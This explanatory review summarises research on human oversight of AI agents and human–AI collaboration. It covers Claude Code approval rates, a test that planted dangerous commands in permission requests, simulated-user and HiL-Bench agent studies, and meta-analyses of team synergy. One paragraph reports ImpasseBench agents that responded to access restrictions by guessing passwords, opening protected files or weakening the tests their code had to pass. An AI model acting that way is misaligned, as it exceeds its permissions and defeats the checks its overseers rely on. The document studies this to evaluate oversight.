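Developers may lose little by giving up step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans.

The 3% of requests that people refuse could include every dangerous one or none, so the 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that people approve requests without reading them. As with reliance on any advice, evaluators have to measure approval separately for requests that deserved it and requests that didn't.

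Anthropic commissioned an experiment to test whether people would refuse a dangerous request from a coding agent. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks with the agent. Once in each session, the experiment replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

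The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers, because they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. The fall over time may also partly reflect which testers remained, if those who rushed through requests were more likely to reach their fiftieth. Anthropic also published the experiment to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. Still, real developers would have to do several times better before step-by-step approval became a dependable safeguard.

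This makes the move away from approvals look less like misplaced trust, since people who stop approving each step may be giving up a check that rarely worked. But it doesn't show that watching works better, and the drop in attention during long sessions suggests that people might also miss problems when they are only watching. Researchers could test this by having an agent attempt a simulated harmful action while approvals are off and counting how many users interrupt in time.

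### A simulated helper for a web agent

Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft measured how much a person's help improves the performance of an agent, Magentic-UI, but they simulated the person with a language model. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that can require web searches, file handling and code. The simulated user commented on the agent's plan, answered requests for help, and gave the final answer if the agent failed to produce one.

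| | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | none |
| With a simulated user running on a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a simulated user who had extra information | 51.9% | 10% |

The extra information included a human-written plan for solving each question. The researchers told the simulated user not to reveal the answer, but it did so in about 6% of the cases where the agent gave a final answer.

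The agent's requests for help can explain less than half of this gain, which Mozannar and colleagues present as a large one from very little help. With the well-informed user, the agent got about 35 more questions right, but it asked for help on only about 16. Even if every request had turned a failure into a success, the rest of the gain would have had to come from elsewhere, such as comments on the plan or the final answers that the simulated user supplied on 18% of the questions (about 29).

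The stronger model's contribution may also show little about teamwork. When that model ran Magentic-UI's agents directly, with no user, the system scored 42.5% on a different set of GAIA questions. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but the similar scores suggest that using the better model as an adviser worked about as well as having it do the task. To show whether the pair beat its better member, the experiment would need to test each simulated user alone.

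The researchers call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in at any time, while the simulated user responded only when the system consulted it. That would follow if real people were otherwise at least as helpful as the simulated user. But real people don't usually have a written solution to refer to, and simulated patients in the British medical experiment did much better than real ones.

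Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 real people use the system for an hour each, on three tasks at once. One noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another accepted five recipes out of six as good enough. Several edited the agent's plan to suit their preferences, which may also be why Claude Code users reject so many plans. Some thought it excessive to be asked to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, but several wanted the agent to ask more questions when a task was vague. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether real people's help raised the agent's score.

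### Testing whether agents ask at the right time

Benchmark designers can record when an agent should ask a question if they create the gaps in its instructions themselves. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 software and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each. For example, a database question might ask for "quick pit stops" in motor races without saying how quick. Most of the gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. The agent can ask a simulated colleague, a language model that supplies the missing fact if the question is about one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

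Trinh and colleagues score the questions with two shares and a combination of them:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent asks 50 questions, of which four are relevant, and resolves four gaps out of five. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%, so asking about everything produces a low score.

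They tested four leading models from early 2026. These are the shares of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts:

| | Database, given all facts | Database, had to ask | Software, given all facts | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
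| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The models could do most of the tasks when they had all the facts, so they failed mainly because they didn't ask for the missing ones. The two GPT models rarely asked and carried on with wrong assumptions. On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved about 35% of the gaps in its information, and only about a quarter of its questions were relevant. The fact that Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks is therefore weak evidence that it asks about the right things.

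The shares of tasks solved make the models look worse at judging when to ask than they are, because a task counts as solved only if the agent resolves every gap. An agent that found each of four gaps 80% of the time, independently, would find all four in only 41% of attempts. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with Ask-F1 as its reward. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on, so the weakness seems at least partly fixable.

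Coding agents may need to stop when something blocks their work, as well as when they lack facts. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) introduces ImpasseBench, which asks coding agents to repair software but deliberately puts faults and access restrictions in their way. Some agents tried to guess passwords, open protected files or weaken the tests that their code had to pass. These agents noticed the obstacle and tried to get around it, which can be more dangerous than wrongly guessing a missing fact.

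HiL-Bench's simulated colleague responds immediately, however many questions the agent asks. A real colleague might take an hour to reply, or might give a useful hint in response to a vague question that the simulation would reject. The best number of questions depends on how long replies take and how much the questions burden the colleague, so it may be lower with a busy developer than in a benchmark that has no penalty for waiting.

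## One hundred and six experiments pooled: when people and AI together do better

In 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, people working with an AI did better on average than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled these experiments in a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. They found the same pattern in their 2026 analysis of experiments with generative AI. The results varied widely, though, and when the person alone was better than the AI alone, the two together did better on average than either alone.

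The researchers registered their selection rules in advance, searched three research databases and kept 74 of the 5,126 papers they found. Each experiment had to report how well the person and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. This excluded studies that never tested the AI alone, and tasks that neither could do alone. Many experiments tested several versions of a system or scored performance in several ways, so the 106 experiments produced 370 effect sizes.

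### A gain and a loss from the same experiments

Average synergy was negative, with Hedges' *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which is a small loss. Average augmentation was +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), a medium to large gain. Both can be true because the baseline for synergy is the stronger member, who may be the person in one experiment and the AI in the next. Two invented experiments show the effect:

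| | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over person | Gain over AI | Gain over the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment A | 60% | 80% | 75% | +15 | −5 | −5 |
| Experiment B | 80% | 60% | 82% | +2 | +22 | +2 |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 78.5% | +8.5 | +8.5 | −1.5 |

On average, the team scores 8.5 points higher than either the person or the AI alone, but 1.5 points lower than whichever of the two is better in each case. The real experiments show a similar pattern. Teams outperformed the AI alone by 0.30 on average, though not statistically significantly.

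Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that using either the person or the AI alone would have been better, judging only by the performance measured. To follow this advice, an organisation would first have to test both to find out which performs better.

### Who was better alone

These are the average results for different kinds of experiment:

| | Number of effect sizes | Synergy | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
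| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |
| Explanation shown | 142 | −0.25 | +0.62 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | +0.65 |
| AI's confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 | +0.59 |
| Confidence not shown | 269 | −0.29 | +0.66 |

(When the person is better alone, synergy and augmentation are the same comparison. The figures in that row differ only because of how the statistical model shares information between groups. When the researchers analysed those experiments separately, both came to 0.39.)

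Synergy varied most with whether people or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI across several tasks. In the fake hotel review task described earlier, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and the team scored 90%.

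Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. Some rough arithmetic is consistent with this. Suppose that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's. The cases then divide as follows:

| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40% | 59% |
| Only the AI right | 33% | 14% |
| Only the person right | 15% | 22% |
| Both wrong | 12% | 5% |

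Suppose also that the team is always right when both the person and the AI are right, and always wrong when both are wrong. For the team to score 69% on hotel reviews, people must have chosen correctly in about 60% of the cases where only one of the two was right. Always following the AI would have been correct in 69% of those cases. With birds, people must have chosen correctly in about 86% of such cases, while always keeping their own answer would have been correct in 61%. Real errors are rarely unrelated, so these percentages are only illustrative.

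*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sets out formal conditions for synergy, which requires the team to beat both the AI alone and the person alone. If people never change an answer they share with the AI, the paper's definitions imply that the team beats the AI only when people overrule it correctly more often than wrongly, and beats the person only when the AI's advice corrects them more often than it misleads them.

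It is hard for people to improve on a very accurate AI. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 70%, again with unrelated errors, the person can correct the AI in only 3.5% of cases but can replace a right answer with a wrong one in 28.5%. Even someone who corrected all of those errors would beat the AI only by replacing fewer than about one in eight of those right answers. Negative synergy with a strong AI therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are unusually bad at judging advice.

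People may also stop trying to correct an AI that performs much better than they do. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" in their analysis of seven clinical case studies. They also found that synergy was still possible despite some over-reliance if the clinicians and the AI tended to make different errors.

### Decisions, creations and divided work

People chose between options or gave a number in decision tasks, and produced open-ended work, such as text or images, in creation tasks. Synergy differed significantly between the two types of task (*p* = 0.006), but the gain for creation tasks was not significantly different from zero (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48).

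Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks combine parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI does well. For example, a writer can decide what a report should argue and let the AI fill in the standard passages. But in most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

Another possibility is that the AI was weaker at creation tasks. Teams beat the AI alone by 1.07 in creation tasks but by only 0.22 in decision tasks, which suggests that the AI often did poorly at creation. The advantage of creation tasks may then partly reflect whether the human or the AI was better alone. The researchers analysed each factor separately, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

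De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 19 studies and found that AI use made different people's work slightly more alike. Measuring only the quality of each piece would miss this drawback, because a collection of stories could become more repetitive even if every story improved.

Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. In one, physical therapists gave feedback on an AI's analysis of a patient, and the AI used that feedback in its assessment. The therapists alone were 75% accurate, the AI alone 87% and the combination 93%. In another, an AI classified the images for which its confidence was higher than the confidence predicted for a person, and a person classified the rest. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries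 written by an AI, and the results scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote alone. Average synergy across the three was +0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the evidence for dividing work this way was weak.

### Explanations and finding out who was right

Neither showing people an explanation nor showing the AI's confidence significantly affected synergy or augmentation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to these features and more to the division of labour.

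Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this conclusion was premature because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. They reviewed all 74 papers to record whether participants received outcome feedback. Two researchers independently coded each of the 370 cases, and disagreements were resolved in a third step. The coding of explanations came from the original meta-analysis.

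Only ten studies, with 98 of the effect sizes, gave outcome feedback. The typical experiment lasted one session, had no practice trials and asked for about 30 decisions. These are the estimates of synergy, with 95% credible intervals:

| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies with AI explanations | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

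In studies without explanations, the researchers found no evidence that feedback made a difference.

The evidence that feedback was related to synergy was strongest in studies with explanations. The Bayes factor for those studies was 21, meaning that the data were about 21 times as probable if feedback was related to synergy as if it wasn't. For all studies together it was only 2.4, which is weak evidence. The evidence that explanations without feedback were associated with losses is stronger than the evidence that explanations with feedback produced gains, because the interval for the gains includes zero.

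Feedback could plausibly help because a person who rejects advice and never learns the answer can't tell whether rejecting it was wise. Suppose an AI that detects fake reviews is right about long reviews 90% of the time but about short ones only half the time. Someone who sees the outcomes can gradually learn to trust it on the long ones. An explanation that shows which words the AI relied on might speed this up by helping the person notice that certain words tend to accompany its mistakes. If the person never sees the outcomes, an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and they have no way to find out that it was wrong. A short session may include too few errors for a participant to learn a pattern, however. In 30 decisions with an AI that is right 80% of the time, a participant sees about six errors.

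This comparison is between studies and isn't randomised, since none of the 74 papers reported an experiment that gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The ten studies with feedback used particular tasks, such as predicting basketball results and screening baggage, and may have differed from the others in how accurate the AI was compared with people. Berger and colleagues modelled only feedback and explanations, so their analysis doesn't rule out these differences as the cause. Only three of the ten studies reported how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial, which would be more direct evidence of learning. The researchers did detect learning when they analysed three published datasets in more detail.

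### Training an AI for the team's accuracy

Another approach is to change the AI's training so that it gives advice people will use well. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, started from a model of how people respond to advice. In their model, people who feel confident ignore the AI. People who are unsure follow it with a probability *r*, which equals the share of their confident decisions on which the AI agrees with them. On the cases where people are unsure,

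team accuracy = *r* × AI's accuracy + (1 − *r*) × person's accuracy

Suppose a person gets half of these cases right. An AI that gets 80% right but agrees with only 70% of the person's confident decisions gives a team accuracy of 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71%. An AI that gets 75% right but agrees 95% of the time gives about 74%. The team with the less accurate AI does better because the person follows its advice more often.

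Amin and colleagues therefore trained two AIs. One learned to imitate people on cases where they tend to be confident, and the other learned to be right on cases where they tend to be unsure. For each case, the system shows the advice of whichever AI is more confident. The researchers tested it on photographs of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and dog breeds, which they often confuse:

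| Training | AI alone | Simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| One AI, trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| One AI, trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two AIs, with the more confident one advising | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The simulated people scored 65.1% alone. Working with the two-AI system raised their accuracy by 10 points, the largest augmentation in the table, but the system alone would have scored 7.5 points higher than the team. The team with the single AI trained for team accuracy was less accurate, but it achieved synergy, scoring almost 6 points higher than either the people or the AI alone. The researchers had stopped training the AIs early, at about human accuracy, to leave room for people to contribute.

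Amin and colleagues tested this advice on simulated people. They estimated people's confidence and typical mistakes from a pilot study of 500 images, then simulated decisions with the same rule that had guided the system's design. The result shows that the system works if people behave as the rule assumes. In the simulation, agreeing with a confident person who is wrong does no harm because that person ignores the AI anyway, but a real person might become more certain of the wrong answer. People who received outcome feedback might also base their trust on how often the AI was right, which would remove much of the reason for training it to agree with them.

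### What an average of 370 results leaves out

The average synergy of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular system. About 98% of the variation between effect sizes in the meta-analysis came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance in sampling participants. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average. Of 315 effect sizes for accuracy in decision tasks, 44% were positive.

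Publication bias is a greater concern for augmentation than for synergy. If researchers publish small experiments mainly when the results are good, the published small experiments will show larger gains than the large ones. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant sign of this pattern for synergy (*p* = 0.438) but did find it for augmentation (*p* = 0.002). They didn't correct for it, so the true gain over people alone may be smaller than 0.64. They reasonably argue that a bias toward positive results would be unlikely to produce the negative average for synergy.

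The calculation may slightly underestimate synergy because it compares the team with the higher of two measured scores, the person's alone and the AI's alone. The higher score is more likely to have been raised by luck, which makes the baseline a little too high. This probably matters only when the person and the AI are about equally good.

Pooling also can't show what would happen in conditions nobody tested. All 370 results came from laboratory or online settings, and most involved one person deciding with one AI's advice. In some, the AI was a simple statistical model, and in others a researcher imitated an AI. The search ended in June 2023, before any current model existed. But average synergy rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to +0.11 in those from 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a possible sign of slow progress.

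### Newer experiments with generative AI

That progress does not show up in the team's newer estimate. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers on generative AI, hardly any of which were in the earlier analysis:

| | Through mid-2023, mostly older kinds of AI | October 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
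| Synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The intervals for synergy overlap, so this isn't good evidence that synergy has fallen. Even if it had, teams wouldn't necessarily have become less accurate, because a better AI raises the score they have to beat. Excluding eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

The estimate of synergy comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the rest did not test the AI alone. As before, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone. Teams beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was better than the person at the task, but not when the person was better than the AI. The earlier finding that people gain from working with an AI weaker than themselves may therefore not hold as well for generative AI.

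Dividing the work was associated with more synergy (*p* = 0.031) and more augmentation (*p* = 0.005), which gives some support to the suggestion from 2024. Explanations were now also associated with more augmentation (*p* = 0.002). But the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

A separate meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found similarly mixed results in medicine. Clinicians using language models did not always outperform the models alone. The quality of clinical documentation improved, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%.

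AI agents did nearly all the work for *AutoAnalysis*, from screening 15,495 records to extracting the numbers, and the analysis updates automatically as new papers appear. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had another company's model review random samples of the same size. That model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full reading, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. Even if the model missed nothing, finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about one in ten of all the papers. The researchers call their own checks a "sanity check" and want larger independent audits.
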